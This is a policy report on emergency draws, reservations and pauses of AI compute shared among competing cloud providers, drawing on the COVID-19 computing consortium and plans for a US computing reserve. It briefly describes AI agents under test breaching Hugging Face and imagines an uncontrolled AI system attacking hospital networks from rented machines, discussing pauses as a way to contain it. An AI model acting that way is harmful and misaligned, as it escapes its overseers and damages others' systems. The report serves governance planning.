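# Emergency access to and pausing of shared AI compute held by competing firms

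## What shared AI compute is, and what an emergency order would do to it

AI compute is the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, along with their networks, storage and power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest model developers, rent much of their compute from other companies, some of which sell competing models. A scheme for shared AI compute would treat the capacity of several owners as one pool. In an emergency, its operator could take machines from the pool for urgent work, call on machines promised beforehand, or halt work already running. As of late 2026, nobody appears to operate such a scheme for commercial AI compute, so an emergency order given today would have to rely on ordinary rental contracts and any emergency law the country already has.

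### From the chip to the model developer

The most important chips here are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of small calculations at once. Nvidia dominates the market and sells them in bulk to cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google and Amazon also design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. A program tuned for one type of chip usually needs reworking before it runs well on another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built software to spread its work across Trainium, TPUs and the GPUs of Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A university laboratory with an urgent calculation is unlikely to have similar software, so spare Trainium chips might be of little use to it.

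A cluster is a large number of chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. When OpenAI announced its partnership with AWS, it said AWS had clusters of more than 500,000 chips. A data centre is the building that houses the clusters, with its power supply and cooling. According to TechInformed, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (H100s, H200s and GB200s) and has more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip. People in the industry often quote only the power figure, which shows how big a site is but not whose work is running there.

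The compute provider is the company that owns or operates this equipment and lets others use it, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs on it. Model developers are usually tenants, though SpaceX, which leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic, also owns the developer xAI. Developers have their own customers, the businesses and individuals who use the model and may never learn which data centre handles their requests.

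Several companies can also share the provider's role. UA.News reports that under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the property and electricity for a data centre and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. In such an arrangement, the firm that can cut the power may not own the chips, and it probably can't save the tenant's work first.

Developers use these machines for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a body of data. This often takes weeks, and all the chips in the cluster depend on one another throughout. If the run stops, it restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Inference is running a finished model, the stage at which, as TechInformed puts it, "models generate responses for users". An inference service handles many short requests on many copies of the same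 model, so an operator can shut down some copies and the rest will keep running, with longer queues.

Anthropic uses most of its compute for training, research and internal work. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $8.95 billion on compute, including at least $5.93 billion on those uses and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which relied partly on estimates and used the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a larger figure from the same prospectus, $9.7 billion for research and development alone. The two accounts don't match, but in both, serving customers took the smaller share.

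The prospectus says Anthropic runs all of this as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so a provider might not know whether stopping a busy row of machines would delay next year's model or immediately cut off a company's customer service.

### One developer, several providers

From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required it to run all its training and inference on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Demand outgrew this arrangement, and in February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of its GPT-4.5 model because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, it had run out of GPUs. The two companies renegotiated some months later. OpenAI now names five cloud companies as suppliers, and Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal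 with SpaceX* gave a comparable list in May 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, supplies its own developer and also rents out capacity, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

| Developer | Main compute providers | Chips | Company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave, Google Cloud | Nvidia, AMD, AWS Trainium, Cerebras, and a chip of its own with Broadcom | OpenAI |
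| Anthropic (Claude) | Amazon, Google with Broadcom, Microsoft with Nvidia, SpaceX, Fluidstack | AWS Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Anthropic |
| xAI (Grok) | SpaceX, its parent company | Nvidia | SpaceX's prospectus, in Willison |

Both of the longer lists have grown since. Anthropic's prospectus adds two specialist cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and a supply agreement with AMD. In November 2026 a smaller provider, TensorWave, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

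Anthropic's spending commitments roughly indicate how evenly it has spread its work across providers. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion up to 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to 2036. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compared two versions of the filing and found that the Google minimum had increased. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion. If its computing capacity is divided in roughly the same way as this spending, no single provider could stop most of Anthropic's work by itself.

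Several of these suppliers also compete with the AI firms they supply. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and that both Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, fund and host Anthropic while competing with it in AI models and services. Google provides computing for ChatGPT in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder. Google also sells OpenAI's newest models in its online catalogue alongside Claude and its own Gemini, according to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud*. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, the successor to the Memphis site, while selling Anthropic capacity there.

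The effect of this rivalry on current supply is less clear. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because AWS, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor. These reports are second-hand, and all three companies have signed very large contracts with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic gives dependence on competing suppliers as a reason for its Direct plan. In an emergency, a provider told to halt a rival's training run would have a clear conflict of interest, because it would stand to gain from obeying and to gain more from delaying the restart.

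### Draw, reserve, pause

An emergency draw gives emergency work access to computing capacity ahead of the usual users. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, 10,000 of them idle, and a team of epidemic modellers needs 30,000. The provider hands over the idle chips first. To free the other 20,000, it must use preemption, which means stopping or moving jobs that tenants are running, and somebody has to choose which jobs.

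The amount of idle capacity a draw would find is hard to estimate. Anthropic says it is short of compute, with more customer demand than it can serve. By contrast, Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* relayed a report in May 2026 that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though outsiders could not tell how much of the shortfall came from weak demand and how much from inefficient use. Markets do move spare capacity between developers, but only as fast as companies can arrange commercial deals. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, which was quick by industry standards, allowed up to a month for the handover.

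A reservation is capacity promised in advance for emergency use. The provider can keep the reserved machines idle, which is expensive but makes them available quickly, or use them for other work that it must clear when an emergency comes. Developers already book capacity years ahead for themselves. Anthropic, for example, has reserved a further $125 billion to $150 billion worth for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News. An emergency reservation would have to come out of the same future supply, before anyone knows who will use it.

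A pause halts a workload and saves its state so that it can resume. For a training run, the operator writes a checkpoint, stops the job and later loads the checkpoint. An inference service has much less to save, but its customers notice a pause at once. They already experience some downtime. Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, put the availability of Anthropic's core services at around 99.1% in May 2026, which at that rate amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. A pause of one afternoon would be much shorter than that. A two-week pause would be far longer, and much more disruptive for the businesses that pay Anthropic by usage. Usage-based payments made up about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn.

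Public debate tends to confuse these orders with other restrictions on AI. An export ban keeps chips from crossing a border, but machines already installed keep running and none become available to emergency workers. A permanent shutdown ends a workload or closes a facility for good, whether or not anyone has saved the workload's state. After a pause, the tenant expects to resume its work, and a draw or a reservation requires a working facility. A ban on releasing a model keeps the developer from offering it to customers, but the developer could still train the model and use it internally, which is already where most of Anthropic's compute goes. A release ban would do little about a system that was out of control inside the company, and it would not by itself give anyone else access to chips.

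### When defenders need the machines that must stop

In a pandemic, researchers may want to simulate how thousands of candidate drugs bind to a new virus. In a large cyberattack, security teams may want to use AI models to find flaws in their own code before attackers do. In both cases, more compute brings answers sooner, at least until laboratory testing or installing patches becomes the bottleneck. The useful order in such emergencies is a draw, meaning a call on reserved capacity.

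An AI system outside its operator's control calls for the reverse. Every machine the system can reach adds to what it can do, so the useful order is a pause, or a shutdown if there is no time to save anything. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about both kinds of danger. It mentions the use of AI for cyberattacks and for designing biological weapons, and the unintended results of AI acting with a high degree of autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that these dangers are likely. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach is better evidence, and it prompted the current bills on government control of compute.

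The two emergencies can happen at the same time. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that AI crises are likely to cascade, for example when a cyberattack sets off a market panic or an infrastructure breakdown makes further attacks possible. Suppose that a system its developer can no longer control is breaking into hospital networks from rented machines. The hospitals' defenders would want AI help to fix the vulnerabilities, quite possibly from the same developer's models running on the same provider's chips. In that case, an order to halt everything the developer runs would stop the attack but also cut off the defenders' AI help.

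A sweeping pause could also do damage. Wilkinson and colleagues list a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers as a possible crisis, with effects reaching from banking to food distribution, and a pause would affect a bank that relied on the models in much the same way. An order aimed at one workload would avoid most of this damage, but someone would have to identify that workload, and the company best placed to do so is the one that has just lost control of its system.

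Even a well-aimed pause may need several companies to act. If the developer is willing and able to stop its own work everywhere, the number of providers hardly matters. Otherwise, each provider has to cut off its own part. Anthropic built its software layer partly to depend less on any one supplier, and similar software could in principle be used to move work from a provider that had complied to one that had not. Suppose there are five providers, each with a 90% chance of acting within the hour. If those chances are independent, there is only a 59% chance that all five act in time (0.9⁵). These numbers are invented, and a common order would make the providers behave more alike than this assumes, but each additional provider is still one more that might not act in time.

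Stopping a model that is already on sale involves still more companies. OpenAI's models reached all three major US cloud platforms in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that they are also on Oracle's marketplace. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through its relationships with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A marketplace listing does not establish whose machines run the model, so someone would have to find that out before knowing which company to order to stop it.

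A draw is easier to carry out because one provider can do it alone, but it is harder to contain because it disrupts tenants who had nothing to do with the emergency, and their customers. The number of tenants affected depends on the site. According to Mint, Amazon dedicates its Rainier campus to training and running Anthropic's models, so a draw there would displace one tenant and anyone using Claude through those machines. On ordinary cloud capacity, the same number of chips might be serving hundreds of companies, and the provider would have no time to consult them.

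## Drawing on pooled compute: the COVID-19 consortium and the plan for a US reserve

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is the closest precedent for emergency use of computers belonging to several owners. From March 2020 it gave pandemic researchers free time on supercomputers and cloud services belonging to government laboratories, universities and companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The organisers set it up in about a week, and the members signed no contracts with one another. In 2021 the US government published a plan for a permanent computing reserve based on the consortium. As of late 2026, that plan does not appear to have got beyond a pilot office.

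### One week in March 2020

Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the consortium in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*. They all sat on its executive committee, so they had reason to present it well, though they are frank about some of its failures. When the consortium started, several owners of large computers were already offering help, but researchers had to approach each one separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, had opened its machines to pandemic researchers on 5 March. Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits, and Amazon, Microsoft and the US Department of Energy had their own programmes.

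IBM staff began discussing a joint effort on 11 and 12 March. That weekend, Michael Rosenfield of IBM took the idea to the laboratories of the Energy Department, which ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers at the time. On 17 March, Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, approached Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer. Kratsios assigned one of his staff to work with IBM and brought in the Energy Department's leadership.

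The group still needed a way to take applications. Manish Parashar of the NSF suggested borrowing one from XSEDE, an NSF project whose system already handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year. By Sunday 22 March the XSEDE team had a version ready, and the White House announced the consortium that day. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March, about two weeks after IBM's first discussions.

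The members also moved quickly because they had almost nothing to negotiate. Each agreed to a short statement that it would provide its computing and expertise free to COVID-19 researchers, take part at its own risk, hold no other member liable, and not try to influence or restrict the others. Nobody had to set a price or decide who would pay if something went wrong. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, but each was giving outside scientists time on its own machines, so none had to hand anything to a rival.

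The same informality meant that members were not obliged to provide the compute they had offered. A company that withdrew in April would have broken no contract, and a researcher halfway through a project would have had little legal basis for complaint. Voluntary participation worked in a pandemic that threatened everyone and in which members gained public credit for helping. It is a weaker basis for a scheme that has to work even when providers don't want to contribute.

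### From application to running job

Researchers applied through the XSEDE website. Volunteer scientists from many organisations judged each proposal on its likely benefit to the pandemic response, the feasibility of its method, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines, and the amount of computing it would use.

Proposals that passed went to a second committee, which matched them to machines. Researchers could ask for a particular supercomputer or cloud, for example because their software already ran on it. The committee was made up of representatives of the members providing the machines, so providers could influence what ran on their equipment. Because there were no formal agreements, the committee could not make a provider accept a project.

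The researcher then went through the host's usual approval process to get an account. This was the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The organisers expected it to be slow, but it typically took a day or two because the hosts put these requests first.

An executive board had the final say on everything, including new members. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had seats on it alongside government agencies and universities. The board met weekly at first and later monthly.

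Brase and colleagues give these figures for the consortium's growth. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.

| Date | Size or activity |
|---|---|
| Launch, March 2020 | Over 300 petaflops |
| 15 April 2020 | 50 proposals received |
| 9 May 2020 | 100 proposals received |
| Within several months | 43 members, over 600 petaflops, over 50,000 GPUs |
| Late 2021 | Over 115 projects supported |
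| End of 2021 | Over 70 publications, datasets and other products |

The capacity figures describe the size of the systems members offered access to, not the amount of computing time they gave. A laboratory could list a whole supercomputer and lend out a small part of it. The organisers say a shared accounting system would have provided usage data, but they never had time to connect the members' machines to one. It is therefore unclear how many of the often-cited 50,000 GPUs were used for pandemic work at any one time.

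### What the projects achieved

Some of the projects produced results that doctors could test. A group at the University of Tennessee, using Google's cloud and an Energy Department supercomputer, identified three already approved drugs that stopped live coronavirus from infecting cells. Two of the group's compounds had reached clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote. A team at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow when two patients share a ventilator, and applied to the US drug regulator for emergency authorisation based on that work.

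Overall, though, the organisers describe the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". Basic research on the virus and early drug discovery did best, because those scientists already knew how to use supercomputers. Projects on patient care could have saved lives soonest, but they were less successful. The organisers put this down to problems that more GPUs would not have fixed: inexperience with large machines, restrictions on patient data, and the lack of a connection to the hospitals and agencies running the response.

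It is also hard to know how much of the work depended on the consortium. Several owners were offering free computing time before it existed, and some of these groups would probably have found a machine anyway. The consortium's clearest benefit was letting them find one in days with a single application.

### What it cost and what it could not do

None of the members charged for their machines, but the effort burdened other people. The most candid account is in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the White House blueprint for a permanent reserve. Pandemic research took computing time from the scientists who normally used the machines, which delayed their projects. The people running the consortium did so on top of their existing jobs, and the blueprint describes the strain on them as significant. It gives no figures for either effect,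 so readers can't weigh the delayed research against the consortium's results.

The consortium also accepted only work that researchers could publish openly. Its members had not agreed on how to handle confidential work or who would own inventions, and settling this would have meant negotiating the contracts they had skipped. A drug company that wanted to keep its candidate molecules secret therefore had little use for the free machines. The organisers think this probably reduced the consortium's effect on treatments.

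The restriction would matter much more in a cyberattack. A hospital cannot publish its network's weaknesses while someone is exploiting them. The National Science and Technology Council lists cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and disaster relief among the uses for which the consortium's model was inadequate.

A third problem was that the consortium had no data agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its organisers believe that involving these agencies earlier could have greatly helped the work on patients and on the spread of the disease. They also wish they had obtained permission in advance to use the government's own supercomputers for this work.

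### The blueprint for a permanent reserve

The council published its blueprint in October 2021, after a public consultation that drew seven responses. The council wanted to settle in advance the arrangements that the consortium had improvised. It compared the reserve to the US Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that the armed forces can call on in a crisis.

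A small permanent programme office would run the reserve. It would recruit providers, write the criteria for switching the reserve on and off, review applications, and hold at least one exercise a year. If a crisis met the criteria, the office would start an approval process. If it did not, the office could ask a separate federal oversight body to activate the reserve anyway. The council did not say which body this should be, so it left open who would decide in an unforeseen emergency. In 2021, an AI system escaping its developer's control would probably have been such an emergency.

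Providers would sign agreements beforehand to release machines in an emergency, in return for either repayment of their costs or funding for extra capacity. The council described the second option for computing centres that already receive federal money. The government would pay for a centre to buy a larger machine than it needs. The centre would use the whole machine for its normal work in quiet times, and in return it would promise to release much more than the extra capacity in an emergency.

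Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a laboratory planning to buy 10,000 processors gets funding for another 2,000 and uses all 12,000 for several years. In an emergency, it hands over 6,000 for some weeks. During those weeks it has 4,000 fewer than it would have bought without the funding, but it has 2,000 more the rest of the time. Displaced researchers would still lose time, though they would already have benefited from the extra processors.

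The council estimated $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million for software to connect the providers' systems. Based on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, it estimated that an agency would need 20% extra capacity, which would cost 20% of its annual computing spending. For an agency with a $100 million computing budget, that would be $20 million, five times the combined cost of the office and software. The council gave no estimate for commercial clouds but suggested exploring ways to reimburse them.

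The blueprint leaves two problems unsolved. The first is secrecy, because the council wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work but also expected users to submit a plan for releasing their data and code to the public. The second is whether a provider could refuse when called. HPE, the only large technology company to respond to the consultation in its own name, argued that a provider should not be able to opt out if its machines matched a need. The council did not explicitly adopt that rule. If members can withdraw when called, the reserve is not much more dependable than the consortium was, but forbidding withdrawal will make it harder to recruit them.

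### An exercise and a workshop

The first exercise took place on 21 August 2024, almost three years after the blueprint. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the event, where Cohen and Patel brought 20 experts together in Washington, DC, to talk through two imaginary disasters: a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. The group considered the eruption at two points, one week and six months after it began.

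The participants came from 14 organisations, including FEMA, the Departments of Energy and Defense, NASA, several national laboratories and two universities. No company took part, because the sponsor wanted to hear from government first. The group discussed what computers, data and staff each agency could offer, who would use them, how to rank competing requests, and which laws would allow an agency to help.

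The last of these was the main obstacle. Participants thought that engineers could resolve technical incompatibilities fairly quickly if they put in the effort. But getting legal authority for one agency to share its machines or data with another could take months, even in a crisis, and might need an act of Congress or a presidential order. Cohen and Patel concluded that agencies should obtain these authorities before an emergency. Competing companies are likewise unlikely to share computers within hours unless they already have a contract.

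The group could not settle what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and participants agreed that the reserve should not be activated for all of them, but should not be held back until another event as large as COVID-19 either. They disagreed about whether it should support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash would affect the climate, or urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes. Research and urgent operations need very different machines and response times.

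Ending an emergency draw also needed more planning. The consortium had wound down without a plan as applications dwindled. Participants wanted the reserve to tell each project at the start that its support was temporary, and then to release machines gradually. This seems sensible for volcano research, but a commercial tenant waiting to restart a training run would want to know the date it could resume.

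Cohen and Patel recommended regular, more detailed exercises with a wider group of participants, including companies and emergency services. Their findings are useful on the law because the participants knew their own agencies' rules. But the exercise was a discussion in which nobody opened an account or moved a job, so it provides less evidence of how quickly a draw on pooled compute would work.

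Companies did attend the next event, a workshop in Virginia on 4 and 5 March 2025 called DECIDE. Its participants included staff from Microsoft, Google and IBM, among them Michael Rosenfield, who had helped start the consortium. According to the SCI Institute's *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025), they found "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, so it still did not exist. They called for exercises twice a year and a new body to coordinate the work. They also wanted exercises to test whether a response was feasible in the time available, which might be ten minutes in one crisis and three months in another.

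Most of the workshop concerned research on models for decision-making. According to the SCI Institute's event page, *DECIDE*, the organisers recognised that access to data was important but put data-sharing agreements outside the workshop's scope. Restricted data had been one of the consortium's main problems five years earlier.

There is little sign of activity since. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office for the reserve, whose members include the Departments of Energy and Defense, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF. The office's stated goals include placing resources and approving access rules in advance. The latest activity NITRD lists for the office is the March 2025 workshop.

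In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council published its annual budget report on federal computing research, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which covers a request for $7.8 billion. The reserve appears in neither the report's table of contents nor its list of abbreviations. The omission is weak evidence, because the report sorts spending by field of research and a small pilot office could easily fall under one of the fields. Still, the plan is most likely dormant.

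### Other pools of computing for research

The government has meanwhile become much more active in gathering computing for ordinary research. The NSF-led National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to AI computing, data and models from public and private suppliers. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026).

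ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects and has more than 25 companies and nonprofit organisations as partners. Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas, both former members of the COVID-19 consortium, will run its new operations centre. The centre will be a standing body that coordinates the providers, which the consortium's organisers said would have helped them. Neither account mentions an emergency role for NAIRR, but adding one would probably be easier than building a separate reserve.

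The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, is larger. On 8 October 2026 eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing and AI tools to it. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and $50 million from Amazon Web Services. So competing AI companies are still willing to donate to a common public project. But the pledges are for planned research, and the White House did not say over what period the companies would deliver the credits or how it had valued them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

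Kratsios and Gil, who both took part in the events of March 2020, are involved again. Kratsios now directs the White House science office, and MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil is an under secretary at the Energy Department and leads Genesis. The programme has also been working on giving researchers from any partner institution access to Genesis resources with a single login, a problem the consortium ran out of time to solve. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* quotes a laboratory official as saying that this took several months and was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. An emergency scheme would have to do that work beforehand.

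National Compute, a private company, is trying something similar with commercial capacity. It plans a network that combines machines from several cloud providers and laboratories, including GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers could buy computing as they need it or reserve capacity for larger projects. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, relaying a report by Politico, gives the company's target as 2 gigawatts by 2030, with 750 megawatts allocated so far. These figures come from the company's working document.

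A government agency could presumably book emergency capacity on such a network, since agencies are among its intended customers. This would be an ordinary commercial reservation. An agency that had not booked enough would have to wait behind the other customers, unless the contract also allowed preemption, which the next section covers.

### How far the precedent carries

The number of chips is no longer the difficulty. On hardware alone, one provider could now do more for pandemic researchers than the whole consortium did. Colossus 1 in Memphis holds more than 220,000 GPUs. Less than a quarter of them would match the GPU count of all 43 consortium members, and its chips are newer and much faster than the consortium's.

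Getting those chips would be much harder. Only ten of the consortium's 43 members were companies. Most of the others were government laboratories, public agencies and universities, which already controlled who used their machines. Most of the scientists they displaced lost time on machines they hadn't paid for. A commercial provider's tenant has paid for its capacity and has often promised its own customers a service that depends on it. A provider that gave that capacity to someone else might well be breaking a contract, and someone would have to compensate the tenant.

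The Genesis pledges give a rough idea of how much companies will donate. Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or roughly $49 million a day. Its $150 million pledge equals about three days of that spending, or less if Anthropic valued its credits at customer prices, which would be higher than its own costs. The pledge is still a generous gift to science, but an emergency draw that took a large share of a developer's machines for a month would cost the developer many times more, and it seems unlikely that any company would donate that much.

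Some of the chips would also be less suited to the work. Many of the consortium's projects simulated molecules or air flow, which often requires double-precision arithmetic to keep rounding errors small. AI models can do without it, and chip designers have followed the AI market. In Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026), an analyst said that the double-precision performance of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips had declined by some measures. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, and AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientists. Drawing on AI clusters would therefore help most in emergencies where defenders need to run AI models, such as to search for software flaws during a cyberattack. For a new virus, the public supercomputers might still be better for part of the work.

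The consortium went from first discussion to first project in two weeks, which was very fast for a pandemic that lasted years but could be too slow for a shorter emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days. In that time, the consortium's organisers, starting from nothing, would still have been explaining their idea to the national laboratories. Even with accounts and agreements already in place, a host would have needed a day or two to admit a researcher, which would have used up much of the time available.

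Members of the consortium also agreed on what the emergency was, and none of them lost a competitive advantage by helping. An AI emergency could easily start inside one developer's systems while its rivals carried on as usual, and a provider might then have to free machines for defenders using a competitor's model. The consortium is even less useful as a precedent for a pause, because its members lent machines to scientists and never had to stop another member's work.

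## Listing the capacity and reserving it through a common interface

A registry of AI compute would be a maintained record of who holds which chips, where they are, and how quickly the holder could free them. A common interface would be one set of requests and replies that works with every provider, so that whoever coordinates the response doesn't have to learn each company's system during an emergency. India and China run partial versions for ordinary customers, and US supercomputing centres tried one for emergencies almost twenty years ago. None of these appears to let a coordinator take machines from a commercial provider's paying customers.

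A coordinator would need a registry because total chip counts greatly overstate usable capacity. Three providers might own 200,000 chips between them, but an emergency team could use fewer than 23,000 after excluding those that are broken, of the wrong type, or occupied by tenants who must stay.

### What an entry records

An emergency coordinator would need more specific information than the total capacity that the COVID-19 consortium advertised. Nine fields would probably cover it, but no existing registry appears to hold all nine. The values below are invented.

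| Field | Example entry | What the coordinator learns | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Provider A owns the chips; a landlord runs the building | Who can carry out an order | Anyone |
| Site | One campus in Ohio | Which laws and which power grid matter | Region public, address restricted |
| Chip type and number | 100,000 Nvidia H200s, 95% healthy | Whether the work suits the chips | Type public, healthy count restricted |
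| Network | One cluster; 100 gigabits a second to the outside | The largest possible single job, and how fast data can arrive | Coordinator |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA; accepts packaged programs | Whether a job will run without rewriting | Coordinator and emergency teams |
| Preemptible share | 20% of healthy chips | How many chips a draw could free | Coordinator, in an emergency |
| Notice needed | 30 minutes | How soon work could start | Coordinator, in an emergency |
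| Emergency contact | Duty engineer and a deputy, day and night | Whom to call | Coordinator |
| Last check | Test job ran on 1 September 2026 | How far to trust the other fields | Coordinator |

The operator field may need two names because, under arrangements such as Anthropic Direct, the company that runs the building may be unable to move a job.

The preemptible share is the hardest field to fill in honestly. It covers idle chips and chips running work that the provider may interrupt, and it changes from hour to hour. Providers have a reason to underreport it if they expect to give up machines without payment, and to overreport it if the scheme pays them to stand ready. Somebody independent would therefore have to test the figure occasionally by requesting the chips.

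The last-check field borrows an idea from SPRUCE, the American system for urgent computing. In their 2007 paper *SPRUCE*, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues proposed keeping emergency programs in "warm standby". The programs would be finished, tuned for particular machines, and regularly tested on them, with the test date recorded. Their mock-up of such a record has reliability scores from 59% to 98%, depending on the program and the machine. They assumed that nobody would have time in an emergency to adapt a program to an unfamiliar computer, and this applies at least as much to today's mix of GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips.

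Some organisations that advised the National Science and Technology Council on its planned computing reserve also wanted machines sorted into classes, such as real-time, large-scale and protected. A coordinator could work out most of these classes from the nine fields, but "protected" would need an extra note on whether the site can handle confidential data.

A registry meant to restrict AI development would record different information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global compute registry as one part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system to prevent training runs above a set amount of computation. The registry would track chips from the factory to the organisations that use them, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. That history would not help a coordinator identify chips that could be free this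 afternoon, but a voluntary emergency registry would miss any cluster whose owner preferred to hide it.

### Keeping the entries from rivals

The commercially sensitive fields are the healthy chip count, the preemptible share and the notice period. A cloud company with 40% of its chips free is short of customers, and a rival that knew this could time its discounts accordingly. Also, if the preemptible share at a site leased to one developer drops from 30% to 2% overnight, the developer has quite possibly started a large training run. Providers that exchanged these figures directly could also face problems under competition law.

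Tenants' names don't need to be in the registry, because the provider can keep them and tell the coordinator only how many chips it can clear. Street addresses, network details and duty telephone numbers are less interesting to competitors, but attackers could use them. The operator's name, the region and the type of chip can be public, since companies usually announce them.

There are broadly three ways to hold the information. In a central register, one body stores every entry in readable form. Its staff can search quickly, plan ahead and notice when two companies have listed the same machines, which can easily happen if one leases them from the other. But a single break-in would expose every entry, and the staff would see every competitor's figures, so a provider could not credibly run the register.

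A sealed register would reduce this risk. Each provider would encrypt its entry and deposit it with an independent body, which could open the relevant fields only after an authorised official had declared an emergency. Opening an entry might require two keys held by separate organisations. Mistakes in sealed entries would go unnoticed, so the body would need permission to open and test a few every month, and the providers would have to trust its staff with what they saw. Nobody appears to have built a register of this kind for AI compute.

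Live queries avoid storing the sensitive figures. The coordinator asks each provider how many chips of a given type it could free within two hours, and for how long. The answers are current, and there is little stored data to steal. However, providers have to be reachable and candid during an emergency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, in its advice to the council, warned that a crisis might disrupt the same machines the reserve depends on. A coordinator who sent queries every hour would also gradually learn what a sealed register was meant to hide, so the scheme would have to limit and log queries.

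The most practical arrangement is probably to keep the fields that rarely change in a sealed register and use live queries for the preemptible share. SPRUCE's designers planned something similar, an automated "advisor" that would combine stored information about each site's rules and past tests with live data on its queues, then recommend where to send a job. They had not built it when they wrote their paper.

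### What India, China and the UK record

India's portal comes closest to a shared list of competing companies' AI chips. The government's IndiaAI Mission signs up private providers and subsidises their customers. NeGD (2025), a digital agency of the Indian government, named seven companies that had bid to supply AI chips in a round that brought the total to 34,333 GPUs. A government page from Digital India, updated in November 2026, gives a total of more than 38,000.

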